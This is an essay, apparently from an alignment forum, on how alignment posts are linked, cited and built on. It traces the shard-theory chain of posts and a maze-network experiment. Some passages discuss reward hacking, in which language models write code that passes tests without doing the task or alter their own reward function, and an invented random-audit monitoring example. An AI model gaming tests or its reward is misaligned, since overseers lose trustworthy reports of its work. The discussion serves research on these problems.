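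Surveys of the field take more work and go out of date faster. When the team turned the Review winners into printed books, it left out a long annual survey of AI charities because few people would need it three years later. Surveys can enter the Review like other posts, but by then they are at least a year old. A play-money prediction market with hardly any trading gave *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* a 24% chance of reaching the top 50.

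A regular newsletter avoids the delay, but somebody has to keep writing it. Shah used to summarize new alignment work in a newsletter and tried to revive it in 2022, but the revival didn't last. When a commenter proposed paying someone part-time to write one, another replied that the job takes very rare skills. The writer has to summarize papers well and also have opinions about them that are worth reading, which is harder.

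### Searching with language models

Ordinary search works badly for conceptual posts because people give the same idea different names. Someone who searches for "spot checks" won't find a hypothetical post called "Surprise Audits" unless its author also used those words. One LessWrong user said that searching is easy once you know the usual terms for a subject, but that learning them can take days or even weeks. A language model can help because you can describe the idea in your own words and ask who has written about it.

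In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one user said that language models already gave decent answers about which posts covered an idea. The user also argued that people waste their time if they write up an idea before asking a model about it several times and running "deep research" reports, in which the model searches the web at length and summarizes what it finds.

Another user, who had tried the careful approach for years, disliked this advice. The research was often so tiring that the user lost interest before writing anything, and nobody learned whether the idea had been new. It could also lead the user to replace something subtle and unusual that a first version might have contained with the standard view, without noticing. People who only read leave no public record of their thinking, so others can't correct their misunderstandings or find them as collaborators.

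The first user agreed there was a tradeoff, but wasn't sure it reflects well on people to show that they have thought about a subject without looking up what others thought. It also makes things harder for readers, because if ten people publish the same idea under ten names, the eleventh person has more to search through and the objections are scattered across ten comment sections.

*Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?* suggests a sensible compromise in which the writer drafts the post, reads the earlier work, and then edits the draft before publishing. The draft preserves the original version of the idea, and the writer still searches the literature before anyone else has to read the post. The user who disliked searching first had thought of something similar but rarely did it, and it takes discipline to look for reasons to rewrite a post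 that feels finished.

Searches for older posts can fail. According to *Some hidden time sinks of the writing process*, finding earlier work outside academic journals can take a lot of effort, and the deep research tools of 2025 missed much of it. A reader replied that searches missed academic papers too, and described finding relevant ones long after a search that should have turned them up. These are only two people's experiences, and the tools have improved a great deal since. But a missed post is hard to notice, because a report can look complete without the most important objection.

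The two users in the 2025 discussion also discussed a more ambitious solution. The one who disliked having to search before posting imagined a site where people and bots would link posts that made the same point, supported each other or contradicted each other. Other users would confirm each link before everyone saw it, and people who found good links would earn karma. A newcomer could then post a half-formed idea and let others work out where it belonged. The other user liked this but thought software would have to do most of the linking and checking, because the people who know the field best barely have time to read, let alone organize posts for others.

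## Which posts get linked, by the forum's own count

LessWrong's pingbacks show which pages link to a post, but not why. In December 2023, a LessWrong developer who posts as Raemon used them to find which posts from 2022 had received the most links. Nobody seems to have published a later count.

### How the software records a link

Much of LessWrong's code runs automatically whenever someone creates or edits a page, according to the site's developer guide. Pingbacks presumably work this way too, so when an author saves a post, the software would search it for links to other posts on the site and add that post to each linked post's pingback list. The list shows the date of the linking page, so a link added years later looks as old as the rest of the page.

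The early lists had large gaps. When the team launched pingbacks in 2019, the software didn't recognize some address formats that LessWrong had used over the years, so it missed many links to and from older posts. LessWrong also showed only the five linking pages with the most karma and didn't indicate that there were others. Readers had to go to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for the same posts, to see the rest. Even so, one user switched the feature on, opened a random post to test it, and immediately found an interesting recent post they had missed.

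Other gaps are permanent, because pingbacks don't record citations in journal articles, private documents, companies' internal notes or posts that don't link to their sources. They can also undercount citations of work published in two places. "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" is both a paper and a LessWrong post. The post had 19 pingbacks in Raemon's count, which wouldn't include links straight to the paper.

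Pingbacks probably understate the use of work that moved into papers or that people mostly discuss in private. They should be more complete for arguments that stayed on the forum.

### The 2022 list

Raemon had wanted for years to sort posts by their pingbacks, mainly to find "hidden gems" for the Annual Review. LessWrong had no such feature, so Raemon queried the database and published the top 100 posts in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. Despite the title, its table covers only 2022.

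The table ranks posts by total pingback karma, the combined karma of all the pages that link to a post. The top post is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. It had 158 pingbacks from pages with a combined karma of 12,484, an average of about 79 per page.

A reader asked whether the count included comments as well as posts. The averages suggest it covered mostly posts, since comments tend to get only a few points. For example, the ten comments that link to LessWrong's FAQ average about four points.

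The table below shows six of the 100 posts. The column for pingbacks per 100 karma is a calculation from Raemon's figures.

| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Pingbacks per 100 karma | Total pingback karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 870 | 158 | 18 | 12,484 |
| "Simulators" | 612 | 127 | 21 | 7,699 |
| "How likely is deceptive alignment?" | 101 | 47 | 47 | 2,907 |
| "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", part 2 | 57 | 30 | 53 | 2,731 |
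| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 862 | 27 | 3 | 1,836 |
| "It's Probably Not Lithium" | 441 | 5 | 1 | 929 |

Karma is an unreliable guide to how often a post gets linked. Of the ten posts on the list with the most karma, only four were also among the ten with the most pingbacks. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", had almost as much karma as the original but about a sixth as many pingbacks. "How likely is deceptive alignment?", about whether a model would pretend to share its trainers' goals, had less than an eighth of the reply's karma but 20 more pingbacks. Thirty-five of the 100 posts had less than 100 karma, so Raemon's method found some posts that voters had largely passed over.

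Karma and links may still be related across the whole forum. The list leaves out posts that nobody linked to, both those with little karma and any popular ones. Many unlinked posts with little karma would make the overall relationship stronger than it looks here, while many popular ones would make it weaker. We would need the figures for every post to know.

Links were concentrated on a few posts even within this group. The 100 posts had 2,272 pingbacks in total, and the five most linked had 537, nearly a quarter. Half of the posts had 16 or fewer each.

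The list is also almost entirely about AI. Only two of the 100 posts are clearly about something else. One is about how experiments can mislead the people running them, and the other, "It's Probably Not Lithium", disputes a theory about the cause of obesity. One of Raemon's readers listed the top 29 posts of 2022 by karma, adjusted for the general rise in karma over time, and counted 18 about AI. All of the top 29 posts by pingback karma are about AI, if we include one on the energy efficiency of the brain. People who write about alignment therefore seem to link to recent posts much more than LessWrong's other authors do, perhaps partly because they write more series and more replies to one another.

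### Fewer links to the reply

"AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply both appeared in June 2022, so age doesn't explain the gap between them. The list has another pair like this. "The shard theory of human values", which sets out a theory of how people's values form as they learn, had 42 pingbacks, while "Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem", which criticizes the theory, had six.

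This may be because authors who want to bring up a dispute link to the post that started it. Readers can also show that they agree with a reply by voting for it, which takes much less effort than writing something that links to it. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and in other cases the reply may have become better known than the original. But if the pattern is common, a newcomer who follows links from recent posts will reach the original claims much more often than the best objections to them, and a low pingback count would be a poor reason to ignore a criticism.

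### What happens when karma counts twice

Total pingback karma gives more weight to links from popular pages. These links probably send more readers to the earlier work than links from unpopular pages do. The weighting also makes the ranking harder to manipulate, since a person can't push up an old post just by publishing a lot of bad posts that link to it.

Weighting pingbacks by the karma of the linking pages changes the order considerably. "Simulators", which argues that language models imitate many different characters and have no fixed goals of their own, had the second-highest number of pingbacks, 127, but ranked fourth after weighting. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post had 73 pingbacks but ranked second, because the pages that linked to it had an average karma of 111, compared with 61 for those that linked to "Simulators".

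The difference is larger further down the ranking. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" and "How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment" each had 27 pingbacks, but the first came 26th, with a total of 1,836, and the second came 97th, with 845. "It's Probably Not Lithium" came 80th with only five pingbacks.

The post in last place had a total of 831, and "AGI Ruin" alone had 870 karma, so a single link from it was enough to put any 2022 post on the list. A link from Christiano's reply, with 862 karma, was also enough. The measure favors posts linked in the year's most popular arguments, and the popularity of those arguments depended partly on titles, timing and early votes.

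A page's full karma also counts toward every post it links to. A roundup with 100 karma and 50 links adds 100 points to each of the 50 posts, or 5,000 points in total. An essay that examines one earlier post in detail and has the same karma adds only 100.

One reader suggested that the team calculate "a kind of Page Rank" instead. PageRank is the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, and it defines a page's score by the scores of the pages that link to it:

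score of p = (1 − d) / N + d × (the sum, over every page q that links to p, of q's score / q's number of links)

N is the total number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. PageRank divides a page's score equally among its links, so each post in the 50-link roundup would get a fiftieth of the score it passes on. The calculation wouldn't use karma. An EA Forum user has run PageRank on that site, but to score authors rather than posts.

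PageRank would fix the problem with roundups, but it could make the problem with series worse, because posts that mostly link to one another keep most of their combined score within the group.

### Self-links

Raemon's figures include self-links, which are links from an author's later work to their own earlier posts. Nine of the 100 entries are from one series, Steven Byrnes's "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", which is about how to make an AI safe if it works like a human brain. Eight of the nine had less than 100 karma. Because self-links count, the series' place in the ranking doesn't necessarily mean that other authors often linked to it.

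Links between parts of the series can explain only some of these pingbacks. The series has 15 parts, so each part can get at most 14 pingbacks from the others. Part 2 had 30, so at least 16 came from outside the series. The nine parts together had 203, of which at most 9 × 14 = 126 came from within the series and at least 77 from elsewhere. Some of those 77 may still be self-links, because Byrnes wrote other posts that could have referred to the series. Other people probably did use the series, but the table doesn't show how many.

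In the comments, one author joked that all of their own posts would probably disappear from the list without self-links. Raemon offered to add a column that excluded self-links, though the published table doesn't have one. Raemon also defended the total that included them, arguing that if an author's follow-up work got a lot of karma, this was a useful signal about the original post, regardless of how often the author quoted themselves.

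This is a good defense of the list for its original purpose. Someone looking for posts to nominate wants to know which ideas led to further work, including work by the same author. But the follow-up may have earned its karma for reasons that had little to do with the earlier post, and an author with many loyal readers will get a high total from self-links alone. Self-links also can't show that anyone else checked an argument or found it useful, so a count meant to measure that needs to count self-links separately.

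Even then, some links would be less independent than they looked. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope worked on shard theory together, so a link from one's post to the other's would look like outside interest. Co-authored posts raise a similar problem if the software records only the account that published them.

### Links that nobody chose for their content

The clearest examples of links without use are under LessWrong's FAQ. Its list on GreaterWrong has 44 pingbacks, 34 from posts and ten from comments:

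| Source of the link | Pingbacks | Combined karma |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly open or welcome threads | 28 | 412 |
| The site's main welcome page | 1 | 549 |
| The FAQ itself | 1 | 96 |
| Other posts | 4 | 157 |
| Comments | 10 | 42 |

Almost two-thirds of the links come from the monthly threads, where the team greets newcomers and presumably reuses the same introduction each time, so the links do not reflect 28 separate decisions to cite the FAQ. The FAQ is also on its own list because it links to itself. Only one of the 34 posts, a puzzle about the inner workings of language models, is about AI research.

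Weighting by karma helps a little by reducing the threads' share from 64% to 33%, but it gives 44% of the total to the welcome page, which is a single link. With a combined 1,256 points, the FAQ would have ranked about 49th on the 2022 list, just above the announcement of a new alignment research group.

Research posts can collect standard links too. "How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment" explains the thinking behind Refine, a 2022 incubator for new alignment researchers. The pages that linked to it averaged only 31 karma, the lowest on the list. Many of them were quite possibly posts by Refine's participants, with a line at the top saying where they had done the work. The table doesn't identify the linking pages, so this is a guess, but it would explain why a post with 87 karma had as many pingbacks as Christiano's reply.

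The list contains several other posts about organizations and prizes, including "We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup" and "Prizes for ELK proposals". People link to these for reasons such as telling readers who employs them or which contest they are entering, so the links are weak evidence of whether anyone agreed with an argument.

### The posts outside the top 100

If LessWrong published even half as many posts in 2022 as it did in 2024, Raemon's list covers only about 4% of them. The other 96% could have had hardly any links, or nearly as many as the posts at the bottom of the list. A post with ten pingbacks from pages with 80 karma each would have a total of 800 and just miss the top 100. We therefore can't use the list to work out how many posts never got a link.

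*lesswrong 260509*, a public copy of LessWrong's posts and comments from May 2026, provides a comparable figure for comments. Of its 45,933 posts, 12,059 (26%) have no comments, and the median post has four. These counts cover posts of every kind since 2005, including meetup announcements, so the share for alignment posts could be quite different. A post with no comments may still be linked often, though posts with many comments and no links are probably more common.

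Nobody seems to have updated Raemon's figures. When a LessWrong user later asked which posts people cited most, someone replied that the site had no live count, only the analysis from late 2023, and guessed that not much had changed. Somebody asked whether the question was about journals, and the user had to explain that "cited" meant links from other LessWrong posts.

### A count that would answer the question

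To find out how often alignment posts get taken up by other people, a count would have to differ from Raemon's in several ways.

| | Raemon's list | A fuller count |
|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | The top 100 from 2022, on any subject | Every alignment post from one year |
| Time to collect links | From about one year to nearly two | Exactly two years for each post |
| Self-links | Included | Excluded, or in a separate column |
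| Value of a link | The karma of the linking page | One for each different author who links |
| Main result | A ranking | The share of posts with no links from others, and the median number |

The fixed period matters because older posts have had more time to collect links. When Raemon ran the query, a post from January 2022 had been collecting them for almost two years, but one from December 2022 had only had about a year. If each linking author were counted once, repeated links from a single enthusiast, or from 28 welcome threads by the same few people, would not look like widespread interest.

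Self-links could change the main result a lot. Suppose a year has 1,000 alignment posts, of which 350 have no pingbacks and another 200 have pingbacks only from their own authors. A simple query would show that 35% of posts never got a link, but excluding self-links would raise that to 55%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

An outsider could do most of this with existing data. The May 2026 copy includes the full text, author and date of each post and of 906,338 comments. Each post's address contains a unique identifier, so a program could search later posts and comments for it and record who linked to the post and when. Older addresses used a different identifier, which the copy also records for posts that have one. The most recent suitable year is 2023, because posts from late 2024 hadn't had two years to collect links when the copy was made.

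The copy leaves out quick takes, so it would miss any links in them. It lists only one account per post, which makes it hard to spot links from co-authors. It also has no field for tags, so a researcher can't use it to separate alignment posts from the rest. The missing information is probably available from LessWrong, which lets anyone request data through a public query page. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* shows people who find the query language intimidating how to do this.

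Deciding what counts as an alignment post would be harder. The simplest rule is to include everything on the Alignment Forum, but members choose many of those posts, so this would miss much of the work that nobody noticed. The AI tag on LessWrong would cover more of that work, but also a lot of news and policy. Two people could instead read and classify a random sample of the year's posts. If the sample contained 400 alignment posts, the estimated share with no outside links would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The same two people could then read the passages around the links and count how many linking authors used the earlier post and how many only mentioned it.

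## What follow-up posts do with the posts they link

You have to read the passage around a link to find out why the author included it. The table illustrates seven common purposes with an invented post, "Surprise Audits", which proposed checking a random 1% of an AI's actions.

| Purpose | What the later author might do | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a term | Call a different scheme a "surprise audit" | No |
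| Giving background | Send readers to the post for an introduction to random checks | No |
| Agreeing | Cite the post as a good case for checking at random | No |
| Objecting | Argue that a single bad action could be enough | Yes |
| Extending | Work out how often to check the most dangerous kinds of action | Yes |
| Testing | Check 1% of a real system's actions and count the bad ones that get through | Yes |
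| Correcting | Point out that auditors miss a fifth of the bad actions they check, which raises the chance of escape from 5% to 9% | Yes |

The rest of this section mostly follows one chain of posts, which began in July 2022 with an argument about how AI systems learn from rewards. The chain shows what follow-up can look like, but not how common it is. It is unusual because its first four posts all made Raemon's list of the 100 most linked posts of 2022.

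### From rewards to shards

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries things and gets a numerical reward when they work. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. He was disputing the view, held by many people, that a very capable system trained this way would want the reward itself and might seize control of whatever produced it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is probably thinking about the trash at the time, so it gets better at dealing with trash. If it later finds out about the button, its training has given it no particular desire to press it.

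Turner built on two earlier posts. In a footnote, Turner credited "Utility ≠ Reward" with the point that training shapes a system *by* reward without necessarily making it aim *for* reward, but went further and argued that reward isn't a description of a goal at all. In the other post, Steven Byrnes had remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily as if these systems planned to maximize reward. Turner thought many of the experts really believed it. Turner also wrote that the idea came out of conversations with Quintin Pope, and wasn't sure who had thought of it.

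Turner has since corrected the essay at least twice. The first correction, in November 2022, withdrew a description of how reward strengthens earlier thinking, because it wasn't true in general of the training methods under discussion. The second and more important one, in September 2023, limited the essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust behavior directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) describes an objection from the commenter gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do aim at reward, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Anyone who follows a link in a post from August 2022 now reaches a different text from the one that post's author read.

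The essay's list of pingbacks had about 245 entries by July 2026, roughly half of them comments. Seven of the linking posts are older than the essay, so their authors must have added the links later. Six of these are Turner's own posts, mostly about why AI systems might seek power. Turner presumably added the links as corrections, to warn readers that the posts relied on the old way of thinking about reward.

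Pope and Turner's "The shard theory of human values", published six weeks after the essay, extended the essay's argument to people. A 2022 summary with the same title from CHAI, the research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations, in this case around friends.

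The new post links to the reward essay and uses the same mechanism. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) place the two posts next to each other in their sequence, *Shard Theory*. The new post extends the idea, though the link is a self-citation, and it led toward checkable predictions. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) says that the theory makes predictions about both people and AI models trained by reinforcement learning.

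### A plan for diamonds

A commenter had pointed out that Turner was much more specific when criticizing other people's approaches than when proposing alternatives. Turner responded in October 2022 with *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a detailed story about training an AI to make lots of diamonds. Diamonds are a simpler target than the full set of things people value. Turner counts the training as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it really cares about diamonds.

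The AI first learns about the world from a large dataset, including recordings of people moving toward diamonds because they want them. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as sapphires or chairs, so that it doesn't just learn to like shiny objects. Next, they give it harder tasks, including chess and real-world mazes, each with a diamond at the end. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further changes.

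The diamond post uses shard theory's vocabulary and another researcher's format for describing a training plan. It also quotes the reward essay to explain why the AI would care only weakly about reward. Turner later edited the reward essay to quote the diamond post, so the two posts now link to each other.

Turner ended with five open questions, including whether shard theory was broadly right and how to make sure the AI developed an interest in diamonds at all. Researchers could study some of these in existing models by looking at what a network learns early in training. In the comments, Turner also invited people to link to any known problem that would make the plan fail.

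One commenter examined the claim that whatever an AI learns first shapes what it learns later, which the whole story depends on. The commenter suspected that this effect would almost disappear in very large networks, although larger training sets might preserve it. The comment is careful follow-up, but it didn't need to link to the post because it appeared directly under it.

### An objection and a reply

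A week after the diamond post, Nate Soares of MIRI published *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Turner answered in the comments, quoting most of the objections one at a time:

| Soares's objection | Turner's reply |
|---|---|
| Training around diamonds won't produce general intelligence, and tasks that require real thinking will create other goals. | The plan already included demanding tasks. The AI would develop other goals too, but could still care about diamonds. |
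| The AI may end up valuing glittering things, or being near diamonds, rather than diamonds. | This is one of the main ways the plan could fail, but fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it. |
| When the AI thinks about its conflicting goals, nothing guarantees that diamonds will win. | An AI that mainly wants diamonds won't choose to change itself in a way that leads to fewer of them. |
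| The original problem was to build an AI that reliably maximizes diamonds, not one that makes some. | The plan never claimed to solve that problem, and MIRI shouldn't have chosen it. |

The exchange clarified the dispute without settling it. Turner assumed in the third reply that the AI would mainly want diamonds by the time it started to examine its own goals. Soares doubted that it would reach that point. Turner conceded that the conflict between goals was still a legitimate worry, and in December added a note to the diamond post to clarify that the story wasn't about a diamond *maximizer*. Soares's last objection may have prompted that note.

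Other commenters looked for evidence in human history. One argued that evolution gave people a mix of drives, such as curiosity and a desire for sex, and that people haven't stopped having children as they've become more capable. Another replied that birth rates do fall as education and income rise, often because people use their new abilities to pursue the other drives. The comparison gives some support to both sides, and neither commenter suggested a way to test it on an AI.

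Another reader said that Soares's post had saved them some writing effort "a bunch of times", even though it didn't cover all of their problems with shard theory. Links like this spread an objection to people who might have missed it, but they count as agreement rather than follow-up because they don't examine the objection further.

### Testing the idea on a mouse in a maze

The diamond plan was far too ambitious to try. It was easier to test shard theory's claim that training produces several influences, each active in different situations. Turner's team studied a small neural network that other researchers had trained to guide a virtual mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares in the maze's top-right corner. The team wanted to know where the mouse would go when the cheese was somewhere else.

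*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) asked readers to give probabilities for various findings before the team published them, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Asking in advance was a good guard against hindsight bias, but some questions were poor tests. One asked how likely the team was to *conclude* that the network had separate parts for pursuing the cheese and the corner. One reader answered 65%, and another wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

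Ten days later, Turner, Peli Grietzer, Ulisse Mini and colleagues published the results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). Their main behavioral test was whether the mouse's straight-line distance to the cheese affected its behavior. If the network had simply learned to collect rewards efficiently, the number of steps to the cheese should matter, but the straight-line distance should not. Based on shard theory, the team expected the mouse to be more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the route was equally long.

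Straight-line distance did make a difference. The team built a statistical model of the mouse's choices from 8,000 mazes and checked it on another 2,000. With four measures of distance, the model was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

One of the four measures had the opposite effect from what the team expected. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork in its path was farther from the top-right corner. The team reported this and said they didn't fully understand it. They also admitted that they had mistakenly expected to find at least a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, when the network's goals were more complicated.

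These results support shard theory only modestly. The team predicted the straight-line effect privately, and the public questions appeared after the first round of experiments. One reader also expected straight-line distance to matter, apparently because of how this type of network processes images. That reader had already heard a little about the results, but the reasoning suggests that shard theory isn't needed to predict the effect.

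The team also found 11 sets of values in the network that tracked the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing one value out of 32,768, though this worked less well for places outside the upper right. A commenter asked why they called this part of the network's motivation, when it might just be a belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simple parts like this one. The experiment couldn't show which description was right, because the mouse would go to the new place in either case.

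### From the forum to a paper

In October 2023, the work became a paper, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues' *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The main analysis used about 5,000 mazes and only three measures of distance, leaving out the one with the puzzling effect. It correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, and the findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks. The paper made the forum result more convincing, but readers have to go back to the forum to learn about the unexplained measure.

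The paper's reference list contains two other forum posts, but none of the shard theory posts. A reader on the forum can get from the reward essay to the call for predictions, then to the experiment and the announcement of the paper, but the paper's references don't lead back to the theory that suggested the experiment. Anyone judging shard theory by its formal citations would miss its best-known test, even though members of the same team wrote the theory and the paper.

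The experiment's most useful result may be a technique that doesn't depend on shard theory. The team recorded the network's internal values with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference a "cheese vector". When they subtracted it from the network's values, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Within about two months, a forum post applied a similar technique to the language model GPT-2. Turner later complained in a comment that other researchers working on such techniques gave both projects too little credit, and asked them to cite the two papers.

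Others also continued to work on the theory. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) went back to a maze-solving network to test whether cheese influences the mouse only within a certain distance. According to the post, nobody had yet settled how to define a shard in terms of a network's internals. Without such a definition, an experiment can show that a network behaves as if it had shards, but it is hard to say what result would prove the theory wrong.

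"Simulators", the post about language models imitating many characters, may have started a similar chain. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* lists four posts on "conditioning generative models", which means getting useful work out of a model by choosing the text it continues. Their subject is close to that of "Simulators", but a similar subject and a high link count don't establish that one post built on another. That would require a passage where a later author used or disputed the argument in "Simulators", as with the reward essay and the diamond post.

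### What Turner took back

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. People called this "reward hacking", and some asked Turner whether it meant the reward essay was wrong.

The essay's reputation had already gone up and down for other reasons. Olli Järviniemi had called it one of the best posts of the year in a review, then retracted the review. When someone asked why, Järviniemi cited uncertainty about the technical details and deference to people who disagreed with Turner. Järviniemi now considered the retraction an overreaction and restored the review, adding that systems might well come to seek reward and that the essay's basic point allowed for this. A reader who saw only the retraction could easily have assumed that someone had found a mistake in the essay.

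Turner replied to the new question in December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that people use "reward hacking" for two different behaviors, finding an unintended way to complete a task and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. The 2022 essay was about the second. As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged a model toward changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

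The 2022 essay supports this distinction by defining its target as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Cheating on a test doesn't by itself show that a system has this preference. The distinction could still look like a convenient way to avoid admitting a mistake, and Turner had drafted a post conceding that some of the predictions were wrong.

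Turner withdrew a 2022 argument that a system would know nothing about reward early in training and so would develop other goals first. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. The correction fills a gap that Turner had acknowledged in the original essay, which didn't analyze language models.

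The December post also makes two falsifiable predictions. The main one is that nobody will publish a convincing example of ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that seeks reward for its own sake. To count, the system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied situations, without instructions or special training to do so. The second is about whether any such behavior would come from the training itself or from the model imitating what it had read about badly behaved AI.

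These predictions are much clearer than anything in the 2022 essay, but the first has a gap. A system counts against it only if it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with its reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Turner acknowledges elsewhere in the post that a system could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and that researchers have no reliable way to test for this. If such a system reliably preferred reward to finishing the task, it would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but it wouldn't count against the prediction unless it also tried to influence the signal.

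## What studies and researchers say about building on earlier posts

The shard theory posts show that follow-up on the forums can be extensive, but they are only one example. Measuring how often this happens would take a study of links across many alignment posts, and nobody seems to have published one. Researchers have instead sorted posts by wording, mapped coauthorship of papers, and counted citations between papers. Forum users have also described their own habits, though most of these accounts come from a few very active people.

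### Sorting posts by subject

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. If a post had no abstract, they used its opening paragraphs. An algorithm then divided the texts into five groups, and the team used each group's main authors and most common words to choose a name for it.

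| Group | Where the work tended to appear | Texts | Texts by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations (basic concepts) | Alignment Forum | 988 | 444 (45%) |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | Alignment Forum | 670 | 165 (25%) |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | arXiv | 593 | 75 (13%) |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | arXiv | 567 | 163 (29%) |
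| AI governance | Alignment Forum | 383 | 70 (18%) |

The last column is calculated from the team's counts for each author. The calculation includes some co-written texts more than once, so the true shares are probably a little lower.

Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a scholarly index would have covered the applied work much better. The theoretical work also depended on fewer people. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154 of the texts on foundations, and when a few authors write so much of a subject, many of the links within it are likely to be to their own work.

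Kirchner and colleagues followed the papers' references to another 1,679 papers, but only to train software to tell alignment research from other AI research. They didn't analyze the links between posts. Two posts can end up in the same group even if neither author has read the other, and the team warned that similar wording doesn't imply a similar method or research agenda. Their analysis also stops in March 2022, when the field was much smaller.

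### Why recent studies count co-authors

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom are connected through a chain of co-authors. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field see as its most important work. They searched both forums for candidates and checked their list against reading lists, including LessWrong's Best Of page. The network is built from papers, not forum posts.

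A commenter suggested adding citations, and noted that Google Scholar listed about 5,000 papers citing one of the 200 papers. The students replied that they had seriously considered this but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought a citation was much more ambiguous than co-authorship, since it can express approval or criticism. And they were more interested in collaboration than influence.

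These are good reasons for a study of collaboration. A study of follow-up could account for a post's age by collecting links over a fixed period, and deal with ambiguous links by reading the passages around them. Co-authorship would miss most follow-up. For example, Nate Soares and Alex Turner argued in detail about how to train an AI to value diamonds, but that exchange would not appear in a co-authorship network.

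Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, made the same choice in a study of 6,442 conference papers. They called citation data noisy and an imperfect sign of how people receive ideas. They found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, either safety or ethics. Authors who never write together can still read and answer each other, so we can't tell from this whether the two camps ignore each other's arguments. The study left out preprints, partly because they hadn't been peer reviewed, and it didn't cover forum posts.

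### Counting citations between papers

Researchers have studied citations of AI safety papers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that papers introducing safety tests for language models average 30.6 citations, compared with 47.8 for other papers on the same topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses data from OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, to compare the safety research of universities and companies by topic and citations. Such studies are fairly easy to do because indexes have already matched the papers to their references. Researchers studying forum posts would have to assemble the data themselves.

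Several projects have had trouble even collecting the posts. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for "transformative AI") aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research by safety organizations from 2016 to 2020, with citation counts. It included 125 technical blog and forum posts from 2019 and 161 from 2020, but Riedel and Deibel called their selection of posts very haphazard. They also warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. In the comments, Riedel added that to judge whether a highly cited paper mattered to AI safety, you would also need to know whether safety papers were citing it.

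*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a much larger database of nearly 4,000 papers, which its creator built by following references. The creator started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's AI model Claude read the ones that looked relevant. This method can't find a post that isn't in an index, however many papers the post cites, and the creator hadn't found a good systematic way to add posts. A commenter offered an existing collection of alignment writing as a starting point, though its software didn't yet collect comments. The creator has since begun to use that collection. Even if the collection were complete, someone would still have to count the links between posts.

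*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether anyone checks the field's claims. In its pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the paper's central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. One person classified the papers, and a larger study with two people classifying them was still in progress.

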